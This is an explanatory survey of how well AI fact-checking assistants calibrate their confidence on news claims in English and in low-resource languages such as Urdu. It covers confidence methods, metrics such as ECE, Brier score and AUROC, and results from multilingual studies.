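# Calibration of AI fact-checking assistants on news in low-resource languages

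## What would it mean for a verification assistant to be well calibrated?

A verification assistant is an AI system that takes a claim and returns a verdict on its truth, usually with reasons and sometimes after a web search. People use general chatbots this way when they ask whether a forwarded message is true, and researchers also build systems only for fact-checking. Many of these assistants give a confidence with the verdict, either as a percentage or as a phrase such as "almost certainly false", to show how likely the verdict is to be right. If an assistant is well calibrated, its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the verdicts it gives at 80% confidence are right. Most research on the calibration of language models has dealt with English, as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the Final Layer*. People also ask about rumours in Urdu, Pashto and Amharic,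 which have far less text for training models and far less evidence online. Confidence that is accurate in English may not be accurate in these languages.

Suppose a message goes round family WhatsApp groups in Pakistan saying that the central bank will withdraw the 5,000-rupee note at the end of the month. A woman in Multan pastes it into an assistant in Urdu, and her cousin in Manchester asks the same thing in English. Both get the verdict "false" with "90% confident" attached. Whether the two numbers deserve the same trust depends on how the assistant arrived at each answer.

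### From a forwarded message to a verdict

Designers divide fact-checking into slightly different steps. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) uses three stages, which extract claims, retrieve evidence, and produce the justification and verdict together. *UrduFactCheck* (Ahmad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for Urdu with four modules, which process the claim, write search queries, retrieve evidence and verify the claim. In a consumer assistant, wording the reply is an additional step.

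The message about the banknote probably contains a greeting, a warning and two or three assertions, so the assistant has to pick out statements it can check one at a time and fill in what the sender left out (which bank, which month). If it gets the claim wrong at this step, it will go on to check a different claim. In an example from *CAAFC*, a fact-checking system from 2026, the model Gemma3-27B was handling a claim about flu and covid in Britain and read in a hidden implication that the data had been combined. According to *CAAFC* (2026), errors in extraction, retrieval and checking persist through later steps and directly affect the verdict.

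The Urdu system next writes two search queries for each claim. One is a question that leaves out the asserted fact ("which banknotes is the State Bank withdrawing?"), and the other states the claim outright. A query that only repeats a rumour can bring back more copies of it. Some designs already use the model's confidence at this stage: the model first reports how far it trusts its own memory on the claim, and searches only if that trust is low. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) replaces this self-report with two measured signals, and the checking strategy depends on which of them are high. In either design, a model that is overconfident in Urdu could skip a search it needed.

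A fact-checker's accuracy can depend heavily on retrieval, the step that collects passages of evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) ran 293 English claims through a fact-checker built on one open model. They first gave it small stores of evidence selected by the benchmark's annotators, then the full collections of some twenty million Wikipedia passages plus archived web pages, keeping the model and its budget the same. With a single search per claim, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. For Urdu claims, a search in Urdu may find very little, so Ahmad and colleagues' system falls back on English. If the Urdu search returns fewer than five snippets, the system translates the query, searches in English and translates the results back, which risks changing the meaning.

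An assistant can give the wrong answer even with complete evidence. In the easy condition of the same experiment, the judging model received the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" to 34 claims that had a definite answer, and the judge had complete evidence for 33 of them. Of those 33, the judge abstained on 15 and gave a definite verdict on 18, which the program's validation rules overturned. One rule accepts a verdict only if the judge has marked at least one passage as pointing the same way with confidence of 0.6 or more, so the judge's confidence in a single passage can determine the answer the user gets. On one claim, about Labor Day, the judge concluded "refuted" in its reasoning but entered "supported" as its verdict, and the rules changed the answer to "not enough information".

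Last, the assistant puts its answer into words. It can express 70% confidence that a claim is false as "this is false" or as "I could not confirm this". The reader sees the sentence but usually not the number behind it.

A confidence estimate made at the judging step assumes that the search found the right passages. If the search missed the central bank's denial, a 90% based on three loosely related news items reflects how the assistant read those items but not the chance that the search failed. *R2VC* (2026), which aims for a fact-checker that gives a calibrated probability of being right, criticises systems that gather evidence, reach a verdict and estimate confidence in one loop, because their faults are hard to trace. The woman in Multan needs a confidence estimate that accounts for possible errors at every step, starting with the extraction of the claim.

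### Many speakers, little text

Ahmad and colleagues report that Urdu has an estimated 232 million speakers, including second-language speakers, and accounts for less than 0.5% of online content. The first figure fits the "more than 230 million" that Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) give in *UrduMMLU*. The second originally comes from a language school's blog and is best read as an upper limit. Shafiq, Tahir and Mehmood (2020) measured the share directly in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found that Urdu made up 0.04% of 2.87 billion documents. Their crawl dates from December 2016, so the share may have changed since. English is the language of 49.5% of websites, according to the August 2026 count in W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). The gap between the two languages is so wide that it hardly matters that one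 figure counts documents and the other websites.

Languages like Urdu are called "low-resource", a term researchers use loosely. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examined 150 papers and found no agreed definition. In some papers the term meant a shortage of labelled data, and in others a lack of software, linguists, money or speakers. Researchers call both Amharic and Quechua low-resource, even though millions of people speak Quechua. The sense relevant to calibration is narrow: a language with little digital text for training and testing models, however many people speak it.

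The amount of text in a language can be out of proportion to its number of speakers for several reasons, and institutions are a major one. Stanford HAI's *Closing the Digital Divide in AI* (2025) contrasts Swahili, which has 200 million speakers but too little digitised material, with Welsh, which has far fewer speakers but extensive documentation. *Alif* (2025) attributes the shortage of Urdu text to limited digitisation of Urdu literature, scarce funding and infrastructure, and the difficulty of annotating text.

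A language's script also affects how much of its news a program can train on or retrieve, because the program must first be able to read the text. Many Urdu newspapers are archived online as scanned pages in Nastaliq, a cursive style whose many joined letters software reads badly. *From Press to Pixels* (Arif and Farid, 2025) tested text recognition on such pages. The best conventional program made about 42 word errors per 100 words, and the best language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, made about 13.

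People type much of their online Urdu in Latin letters. *Low-Resource Transliteration for Roman-Urdu and Urdu Using Transformer-Based Models* (Butt, Varanasi and Neumann, 2025) traces the habit to early computers and phones that lacked the native script. Urdu in Latin letters has no standard spelling, so the word for "what" appears as "kia", "kya" or "keeya", and a search for one form can miss the others.

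Urdu does have basic software. In *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, Pava, Mullaney and colleagues distinguish a shortage of data from a shortage of digital tools such as keyboards, fonts and spell-checkers, and put Urdu in the second-highest of five classes for tools, along with Basque and Irish. An assistant can therefore converse easily in Urdu and still have little Urdu evidence to go on, so its fluency is a poor guide to its accuracy.

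### Four ways to get a confidence

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. The **token probability** of the verdict can serve as confidence. This works most cleanly in multiple-choice tests, where Zhou and colleagues define confidence as the probability of the option that the model picks:

$$\text{Conf}(x) = \max_i \, p_i$$

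They note that confidence in open-ended answers depends on the method and is unstable. A verification assistant raises a further difficulty because, once it has written three paragraphs arguing that the banknote rumour is false, the word "false" is nearly certain to follow, even if the arguments are weak.

**Verbalized confidence** is the number or phrase that the model writes when a prompt asks how confident it is. The verifier in *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* (2026) returns a label, its reasoning and a score between 0 and 1 in a single reply, and the system uses the score to decide which verdicts to re-examine. The paper calls this re-examination "calibration", though it revises the verdict and does not change what the score means. Verbalized confidence requires no access to the model's internals, so it is the only kind that an ordinary user can get from a chat window. But it is generated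 text, like the rest of the reply, and is not guaranteed to track accuracy.

**Agreement among repeated answers** comes from checking the same claim several times. If nine runs out of ten return "false", the confidence is 0.9. Pavlíček and colleagues found that identical requests could receive different verdicts. Ten runs take ten times as much computation as one, and the method misses any error that the model makes every time. If the only Urdu page about the banknote repeats the rumour, all ten runs may well agree on the wrong verdict.

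A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes on the way to an answer. In the version of Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, the probe takes a weighted average of the states $\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}$ over all layers $\ell$, with learned weights $\alpha_\ell$, and converts the result into a probability that the answer is right:

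$$\hat{p} = \sigma\!\left(\mathbf{v}^\top \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell \, \mathbf{h}^{(\ell)} + b\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ and $b$ are also learned, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A probe requires access to the model's internals and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

### Measuring the match

Take $n$ verdicts. Verdict $i$ has confidence $p_i$ and outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the verdicts into bins of similar confidence, often ten of them, and averages the distance between accuracy and mean confidence, giving fuller bins more weight:

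$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_b) - \text{conf}(B_b)\bigr|$$

An ECE of zero means perfect calibration. Because ECE uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Zhou and colleagues measured an average ECE of 23.1% for LLaMA3 outside English, compared with 4.6% in English. Outside English, the model was underconfident, with accuracy above what its probabilities implied. A user who knew only the 23.1% figure would not know whether to adjust the model's probabilities up or down.

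The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A verdict given with 90% confidence scores 0.81 if it is wrong and 0.01 if it is right. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an assistant gets its best expected score by stating the true probability for each claim. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, as Kyriakou and colleagues point out. An assistant can bring it close to zero by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every verdict.

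AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones. Draw one right and one wrong verdict at random:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC of 1 means that every right verdict has a higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would ruin the calibration of a well-calibrated assistant without changing its AUROC.

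The assistant can use the ranking to decide when to abstain. It gives a verdict when its confidence reaches a threshold $t$ and otherwise declines. Coverage is the share of claims that get a verdict, and selective accuracy is the share of those verdicts that are right.

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|\{i : p_i \ge t\}|}{n}, \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{sel}} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,p_i \ge t} o_i}{|\{i : p_i \ge t\}|}$$

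Some systems have no explicit threshold and let the model choose "uncertain" as a third verdict. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested one of these, built on GPT-5.4, on 95 claims. It declined 6 and was right on 97.8% of the other 89. The same model with ordinary web search and no third verdict answered all 95 and was right on 97.9%. Each system made two mistakes. Abstention helps only when an assistant withholds verdicts it would have got wrong, and six claims are too few to tell whether this one did.

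Evaluators also have to choose how to score abstentions. Yang counts "uncertain" as a wrong answer in ECE and keeps its confidence, so a system that is quite sure that the evidence is inadequate looks overconfident. In the Brier score, the same verdict receives a fixed penalty of 0.25. Anyone comparing two assistants on these measures has to check that both were scored the same way.

### Ninety percent in two languages

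Suppose the assistant from the banknote example judges 100 claims in English and 100 in Urdu, stating 90% confidence each time. It is right on 88 of the English claims and 66 of the Urdu claims. These numbers are invented.

All verdicts in a language have the same confidence, 0.90, so they fall into one bin and ECE is the gap between that confidence and the accuracy. The gap is 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 in English, which is well within the noise for 100 claims, and 0.90 − 0.66 = 0.24 in Urdu. The Brier score is 0.88 × 0.01 + 0.12 × 0.81 = 0.106 in English and 0.66 × 0.01 + 0.34 × 0.81 = 0.282 in Urdu. AUROC is 0.5 in both languages because right and wrong verdicts have the same confidence.

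The obvious repair is to lower the Urdu confidence to 66%. ECE drops to 0. The Brier score improves to 0.66 × 0.1156 + 0.34 × 0.4356 = 0.224, which is still more than twice the English figure. When confidence never varies, the Brier score splits into two parts, with $c$ for the stated confidence and $a$ for the accuracy:

$$\text{Brier} = (c - a)^2 + a(1 - a)$$

The repair removes the first part, 0.058. The second part, 0.224, arises because the assistant is wrong on a third of the claims and its confidence does not distinguish them from the rest. No single number applied to all Urdu claims can reduce this part.

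The woman in Multan is better off because the assistant no longer overstates its confidence. But it gives the same 66% for the banknote claim, a rumour about a vaccine and a quotation from a minister, so she can't tell which of these verdicts to doubt. Abstention fails too, because the assistant answers everything if the threshold is 66% or lower and nothing if it is higher.

Suppose instead that the assistant had the same overall accuracy but could separate its more reliable Urdu verdicts from its less reliable ones. It gives 40 verdicts with 90% confidence and is right on 36, and gives the other 60 with 50% confidence and is right on 30. It is still right on 66 out of 100 and its ECE is still 0, but AUROC rises to 0.71 and the Brier score falls to 0.186. With a confidence threshold of 80%, the assistant answers 40 claims, gets 90% of them right, and declines the other 60.

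| Assistant | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, always 90% | 88% | 0.02 | 0.106 | 0.50 |
| Urdu, always 90% | 66% | 0.24 | 0.282 | 0.50 |
| Urdu, always 66% | 66% | 0 | 0.224 | 0.50 |
| Urdu, 90% or 50% | 66% | 0 | 0.186 | 0.71 |

An assistant can therefore do worse in Urdu than in English in three ways: it can be right less often, its confidence can match its accuracy less closely, and its confidence can do less to distinguish its errors from its correct answers. Improving one does not necessarily improve the others. Giving every answer the same confidence does less harm in English only because the assistant makes fewer errors there, 12 in 100 compared with 34 in 100 in Urdu.

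In real measurements too, the method with the better ECE can have the worse AUROC. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for several methods on trivia questions with the model Llama 3.1 8B. Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits a curve from raw scores to observed accuracy, had the best ECE, 0.013, but its AUROC of 0.495 was no better than chance. HalluMeasure had the best AUROC, 0.638, but an ECE of 0.242. Kyriakou and colleagues found the same pattern with the model Qwen3 8B. A baseline that used only the model's past accuracy had an ECE of 0.04 but an AUROC of 0.50, which means it could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their probe, tested in French, the language they had trained it on, had a worse ECE, 0.12, but a better AUROC, 0.82.

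## Are language models worse calibrated outside English?

Language models are usually worse calibrated outside English, but the size of the gap depends on the model. In most tests, a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well in other languages than in English. Models also differ in whether they are overconfident or underconfident in those languages. Nearly all the evidence comes from exam questions and similar tasks, and most of it from small open models.

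### Early results

Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022) made the first measurements in *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*. They trained two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, on English examples of a task, then tested them on the same task in other languages. On XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, XLM-R's expected calibration error (ECE) was 7.3% in English, 13.3% on average in the other languages and 19.1% in Swahili. ECE was higher in languages with less training text and in languages whose grammar is less like that of English. The link with the amount of text was strong on XNLI and a commonsense test (correlations of −0.80 and −0.85) but weaker on product reviews (−0.41), where all the languages had plenty of text. One exception was mBERT on the commonsense test, where its ECE was about 23% both in English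 and in the other languages.

In *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (2023), Yang, Dan and colleagues trained five models on English questions about short passages and tested them in 12 languages. The share of wrong answers rose from 33% in English to 56% in the other languages, while expected calibration error (ECE) rose proportionally more, from 7.3% to about 18%. The paper was published in a journal in 2026, but its newest model, LLaMa2, dates from 2023.

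*MLINGCONF* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later tested two chat models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1, in English, Chinese, Japanese, French and Thai, on trivia, science, commonsense and arithmetic. It measured confidence in three ways, including verbalized confidence. Averaged over tasks and methods, GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 23% in English and 41% in Thai, but its AUROC hardly changed (0.69 and 0.68). Later work with more languages does not support the finding that AUROC stays stable. This matters for low-resource languages because a poor ranking is harder to correct than a wrong level of confidence.

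### Eight models in up to 122 languages

The largest study is by Zhou and colleagues, first posted in October 2025 and since revised. They tested eight families of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of human-translated multiple-choice questions. MMMLU has exam questions on academic subjects in 15 languages, and they used 1,000 per language. Belebele tests reading comprehension in 122 language variants, with 400 questions each. Every prompt included eight worked examples in the language of the test. They measured confidence as the token probability of the chosen option.

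The results on MMMLU were:

| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6% | 23.1% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Aya | 20.7% | 26.8% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Mistral | 23.9% | 34.2% | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8% | 21.2% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Phi | 20.5% | 27.1% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1% | 26.2% | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1% | 13.7% | 0.82 | 0.73 |
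| Olmo3 | 28.7% | 27.2% | 0.65 | 0.56 |

AUROC was lower outside English in all eight models, by 0.06 to 0.16, and the difference was larger than the sampling error in every model except Olmo3. The evidence on ECE is weaker. ECE was higher outside English by more than the sampling error in five models, but Olmo3, which was badly calibrated in every language, had a slightly higher ECE in English than elsewhere.

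Training on more languages seems to shrink the ECE gap but not the AUROC gap. Qwen2.5 was trained on text in 29 languages and Qwen3 on text in 119. The ECE gap fell from 5.5 points in Qwen2.5 to 1.6 in Qwen3, while the AUROC gap went from 0.08 to 0.09.

Some of the averages include languages in which a model barely worked. Mistral got 0.1% of the Bengali questions right and 1.6% of the Hindi ones, when guessing among four options would get 25%. Scores that low probably mean the model failed to answer in the required form. In the six languages other than English where Mistral's accuracy was well above chance (German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Indonesian), its ECE averaged 24.9%, only a point above the English figure. So most of Mistral's ten-point gap comes from languages it could barely handle.

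Belebele covers many more low-resource languages. Zhou and colleagues compared LLaMA3's results on it with each language's share of Common Crawl pages, a stand-in for LLaMA3's unpublished training data. Discrimination was generally better in languages with a larger share, with a rank correlation of 0.66 for AUROC (1 would mean that the two orders agree perfectly). The Brier score, where lower is better, also tended to improve as the share grew, with a correlation of −0.59.

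LLaMA3's ECE on Belebele, however, was similar in English (4.0%), Southern Pashto (3.1%) and Amharic (5.0%). In Urdu, which Belebele covers in two scripts, it was 19.7% in one and 4.3% in the other. ECE alone doesn't capture how much worse the model did in Pashto than in English. It answered 48% of the Pashto questions correctly, compared with 88% of the English ones, and its AUROC was 0.68 in Pashto and 0.88 in English.

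### Too confident or not confident enough

Zhou and colleagues found that language models can be overconfident or underconfident outside English. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. On one set of MMMLU questions, its confidence averaged 77%, but its accuracy was 49%. LLaMA3's average confidence was close to its accuracy in English (59% and 61%), but it was underconfident in other languages, with 34.5% confidence and 41% accuracy.

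Zhou and colleagues attribute this to training priorities, because LLaMA3's developers did most of their final tuning in English and Aya's cared more about covering languages than about calibration. That explanation is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish it.

The average also hides which languages LLaMA3 was underconfident in:

| Language | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
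|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 58.8% | 4.6% | 0.80 |
| German | 44.4% | 33.8% | 25.8% | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 43.0% | 24.0% | 28.4% | 0.62 |
| Arabic | 38.2% | 29.5% | 33.1% | 0.61 |
| Swahili | 32.2% | 31.5% | 23.8% | 0.61 |
| Yoruba | 27.4% | 29.4% | 8.2% | 0.58 |
| Chinese | 23.1% | 23.2% | 41.9% | 0.51 |

LLaMA3's confidence was well below its accuracy in Japanese and German, which have a great deal of text online. In Swahili its confidence roughly matched its accuracy on average, and in Yoruba it was slightly too high. Underconfidence in other languages is therefore not a reason to trust LLaMA3's Yoruba answers more.

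Yoruba also has the lowest ECE of any language except English. The model answered 27.4% of the questions correctly, barely better than guessing, and its confidence averaged 29.4%. An assistant like this could accurately report that it was guessing about a claim in Yoruba, but it could not otherwise help a user check the claim.

The Arabic and Chinese rows are harder to accept. In Chinese, mean confidence and accuracy were almost equal, but the ECE was 41.9%, the worst in the table. The Brier score, at 0.196, was among the best outside English. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues explain that accuracy in Chinese had fallen below chance, with confidence clustered at a similar level, and that low confidence on mostly wrong answers improves the Brier score. They advise against interpreting calibration measures in such cases. The advice is sound, but the explanation doesn't account for the ECE.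 If most confidences are near 23% and accuracy is 23%, ECE should be small. The explanation also doesn't cover Arabic, where accuracy was well above chance and mean confidence was about nine points below accuracy, but the ECE was 33%. ECE can exceed the overall difference when a model is far too confident on some answers and not nearly confident enough on others, but in Arabic the average confidence of right and wrong answers differed by less than four points.

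Without these two languages, LLaMA3's average ECE outside English would still be about 21%. But Swahili has a milder form of the same problem, so the model's fivefold gap is best treated as approximate. AUROC and the Brier score, which don't depend on sorting answers into bins, were also clearly worse outside English.

The table also shows that LLaMA3's confidence averaged 24.0% in Japanese. This would be impossible if the probabilities of the four answers added up to one, because the highest would be at least 25%. Apparently some of the probability went to tokens other than the four answer letters. If so, part of the model's underconfidence may reflect uncertainty about how to write the answer rather than which answer is right.

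### The direction changes when the model writes its own answer

Zhou and colleagues' two tests without answer options are small but especially relevant here, because verification assistants write their answers. They gave LLaMA3 factual questions in seven languages and mathematical word problems in eight, and estimated its confidence in four ways. Averaged over the four methods, ECE on the factual questions was 17.6% in English and 35.4% in the other languages. On the word problems, it was 14.7% in English and 30.1% in the other languages. With verbalized confidence alone, ECE on the factual questions was 26.9% in English and 41.1% in the other languages.

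In the hardest languages these errors are overconfidence. LLaMA3 solved 14% of the Bengali word problems, and its ECE was 73% when Zhou and colleagues computed confidence from the probabilities of the words in the answer. With accuracy at 14%, confidence can be at most 14 points too low on average, so most of the 73 points must come from overconfidence. The same model had appeared underconfident on multiple-choice questions, where it did not have to write out a solution. The figures for factual questions may be somewhat inflated, because an answer counted as correct only if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it, and a correct Russian name with a different case ending could be marked wrong.

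The way confidence is measured can matter as much as the language. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that verbalized confidence was 25 to 60 points higher than token probabilities on the same questions. A model could therefore be underconfident when measured by token probabilities, as LLaMA3 was in Japanese, and still give a Japanese user an answer that expresses near certainty.

A model can also state lower confidence in another language even when it is more accurate there. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged how hard encyclopedia articles were to read. It was right more often on the French articles than on the English ones (94.7% against 88.7%) but stated lower confidence (7.6 against 8.0 on a scale that ended at 9). This suggests that a model's stated confidence can drop merely because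 the text isn't in English, but French is a high-resource language, so the result is weak evidence about Urdu.

### Better calibration before the last layer

Only the last layer of a language model normally produces the output. Zhou and colleagues asked what confidence they would get from the earlier ones. The last step of the model is a matrix $W$ that turns the internal state $\mathbf{h}^{(L)}$ of the final layer $L$ into a score for every token. They applied the same matrix to the state at each earlier layer $\ell$ and looked up the probability of the answer $\hat{y}$ that the model finally gave:

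$$\text{Conf}_\ell(x) = \bigl[\text{softmax}(W\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)})\bigr]_{\hat{y}}$$

The answer stays the same throughout, and only the confidence changes from layer to layer.

In English, LLaMA3's calibration improved up to the last layer. In most other languages, it was best earlier, from about layer 24 of 32, and then got worse. Expected calibration error (ECE) at layer 29 was more than 13 points lower than at the last layer in German and more than 16 points lower in Hindi, but slightly higher in English. The other model families and a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model showed a similar pattern.

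To check that the improvement didn't depend on a lucky choice of layer, Zhou and colleagues chose one layer using some of the MMMLU questions and tested it on others. ECE averaged over all languages fell from 22.4% to 14.3% in LLaMA3 and from 24.4% to 17.6% in Aya. AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.71 in LLaMA3 but fell slightly in Aya. The open factual questions are the closest of these tests to checking a claim from memory. On those questions, a single layer chosen in the same way lowered ECE outside English only from 25.7% to 24.0%, and raised it in English from 15.5% to 25.0%.

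To explain this pattern, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the late-intermediate layers hold a representation of meaning that languages share, and that the last layers then adapt it to an output shaped mainly by English. Three observations fit this explanation: English is the exception to the pattern, earlier research had found shared representations in the same region of the network, and the models with the most English-centred tuning had the largest gaps. But none of these observations tests the cause directly. A direct test would compare the same model before and after its English tuning to see whether the last layers' calibration in other languages gets worse.

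A simpler process may explain part of it. As a model settles on an answer, its confidence tends to grow from layer to layer. If the model ends up overconfident, its confidence will have matched its accuracy at some earlier layer by coincidence, whatever that layer represents. This would fit the results on Bengali word problems, where one measure of confidence had an ECE of 66% at the last layer and under 2% at layer 23. It wouldn't explain why AUROC, which depends only on the order of the confidences, improved in LLaMA3.

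*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that instruction-tuning on well-resourced languages raised models' confidence in low-resource ones with little or no gain in accuracy. That would produce overconfidence, whereas LLaMA3 was underconfident on exam questions.

### Newer and larger models

The gap is smaller in recent models tuned specifically to give probabilities. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen et al., 2026) compared 25 "decision models" in English and 13 other languages on matching questions. These models return a probability for each of a set of options, and companies use them to route requests or block harmful ones. They have 26 to 57 billion parameters and derive from Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8.

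From English to the other languages, accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average, but confidence fell by only 1.8. In Swahili, accuracy fell by 7.3 points and confidence by 3.9. Confidence in English was only 0.4 points above accuracy on average, so most of the overconfidence in the other languages came with the change of language. AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.87 on average, a much smaller drop than Zhou and colleagues found in their models.

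A small average gap in calibration can still matter when a model accepts only answers above a confidence threshold. Du and colleagues set each model's threshold so that 95% of the answers it accepted in English were right. At the same threshold in Tamil, 90% were right, so the error rate among accepted answers doubled. An assistant whose developers had used English to tune when it abstains would have the same problem, and its Tamil users would have no way of noticing.

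In Tamil, all eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy, while none of the other 17 lost more than 5.7. In German, Spanish and Malay, the two groups were about equal. So a model that does well in one language other than English, such as German, may do badly in another, such as Tamil.

Du and colleagues also gave the models the same questions in a human translation and in a translation by a language model. Accuracy was higher on the machine translation in all 23 comparisons. On XNLI, it was 91% in English, 87% in machine translation and 81% in human translation. Machine translations probably stay closer to the English wording. A machine-translated test will therefore make a model look more reliable in Tamil than it is with text that a Tamil speaker wrote, which is a reason to distrust small gaps between English and other languages.

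ECE again depended on how it was calculated. Averaged across task types, it was 7.2% in English and 9.5% in both Swahili and Tamil. When Du and colleagues pooled all of a language's questions before calculating it, English was slightly worse (5.2%) than Swahili (4.3%) and Tamil (5.0%).

There is very little evidence on the leading assistants. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematical, logical and factual questions in English and in a Marathi translation. Most differences in ECE between the two languages were small and within the margin of error, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 did somewhat worse on factual recall in Marathi. This suggests that the large gaps in small models may not carry over to the assistants most people use. But the study covered only one language other than English and used translated benchmark questions, and the exception was in factual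 recall, which an assistant relies on when it judges a claim without searching. There appear to be no published calibration results for leading 2026 models across several languages.

### From exam questions to news

Exam questions are useful for comparing calibration across languages because the right answers are known and the same questions exist in every language. A drop in AUROC from English to Yoruba therefore can't be due to harder questions, unless poor translation made them harder. Such a clean comparison would be difficult with news, because different rumours circulate in different languages.

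Some of the tasks also resemble steps in fact-checking. An assistant that compares the rumour about the 5,000-rupee note with a statement from the central bank has to decide whether the statement supports the rumour, contradicts it or does neither. XNLI tests this kind of judgement. Of the 19 sets of matching questions that Du and colleagues used, XNLI showed the largest loss of accuracy outside English, 9.8 points, while confidence fell by only 4.0. On mathematical and logical reasoning, accuracy and confidence fell together. These results tentatively suggest that a verification assistant working in Urdu is most likely to be overconfident when reading the evidence.

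But the tests leave out most of what makes news difficult. They don't require the model to find the claim in a forwarded message or to search for evidence, and the facts in them were settled before the model's training. The model chooses from a list that always contains the right answer. Since most of the questions were first written in English, they tend to cover topics that are well documented in English.

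Xue and colleagues tried to get around this last limitation with 857 questions about the culture, geography and society of the places where their five languages are spoken. Accuracy and confidence estimates were both best when these questions were asked in the local language, such as Japanese for questions about Japan. If that held for Pakistan, the woman in Multan might be better off asking in Urdu than her cousin is asking in English. That is uncertain because Xue and colleagues tested no low-resource language. They class Thai as middle-resource and the other four as high-resource.

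## How do models do on real fact-checked claims in many languages?

Models usually judge real claims less accurately outside English, but the gap varies widely and doesn't simply follow the amount of text available in each language. Very few of these tests recorded a model's confidence in each verdict. Most measured only accuracy, and some also counted how often a model declined to give a definite verdict, which is related to calibration but not the same.

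### Five thousand claims and nine models

*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring confidence on news claims. The researchers tested nine models on 5,000 claims in 47 languages that 174 fact-checking organisations had rated. The study appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, but the models date from 2024 or earlier: Llama-2 in three sizes, two Mistral models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-preview. None could search the web, so they had to judge the claims from memory. The researchers kept only claims rated plainly true or false, and dropped those with ratings such as "misleading". About 59% of the final set was false.

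They used four prompts. Three imitate an ordinary user's question by adding "Is this true?", "Is this false?" or "Is this true or false?" in the language of the claim. The fourth is a long instruction in English to act as a professional fact-checker and answer "True", "False" or "Other", choosing "True" or "False" only when absolutely certain. They tested o1-preview with only the fourth prompt because of the cost.

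For the three everyday prompts, annotators read the replies in English translation and marked each as True, False or Other. They applied the labels strictly, so "This statement is likely true" counted as Other, as did "partly true" and replies that the model could not verify the claim. If an assistant had told the woman in Multan that the banknote rumour was "probably false", annotators would have marked the reply as Other, the same as if it had given no answer.

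Qazi and colleagues used these labels to calculate selective accuracy and coverage. Coverage, which they call the certainty rate, is the share of claims that received a definite verdict.

Smaller models gave definite verdicts on more of the claims, but a larger share of those verdicts were wrong. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 gave a definite verdict on up to 88% of claims, depending on the prompt, and around 60% of those verdicts were correct. GPT-4o gave one on only 38% to 44% of claims, but up to 89% of its verdicts were correct. The exception was o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which gave a definite verdict on 72% of claims and was right on 84% of those.

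### Far fewer verdicts in Hindi

Qazi and colleagues compared the four languages with the most claims: English (1,769), Portuguese (734), Spanish (525) and Hindi (399). Their counts of definite verdicts, taken over the three everyday prompts, give these certainty rates:

| Model | English | Portuguese | Spanish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 79% | 82% | 68% | 45% |
| Llama-2 13B | 83% | 82% | 63% | 42% |
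| Llama-2 70B | 72% | 64% | 39% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 59% | 49% | 21% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 62% | 51% | 45% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 59% | 53% | 49% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 27% | 22% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 41% | 32% | 30% |
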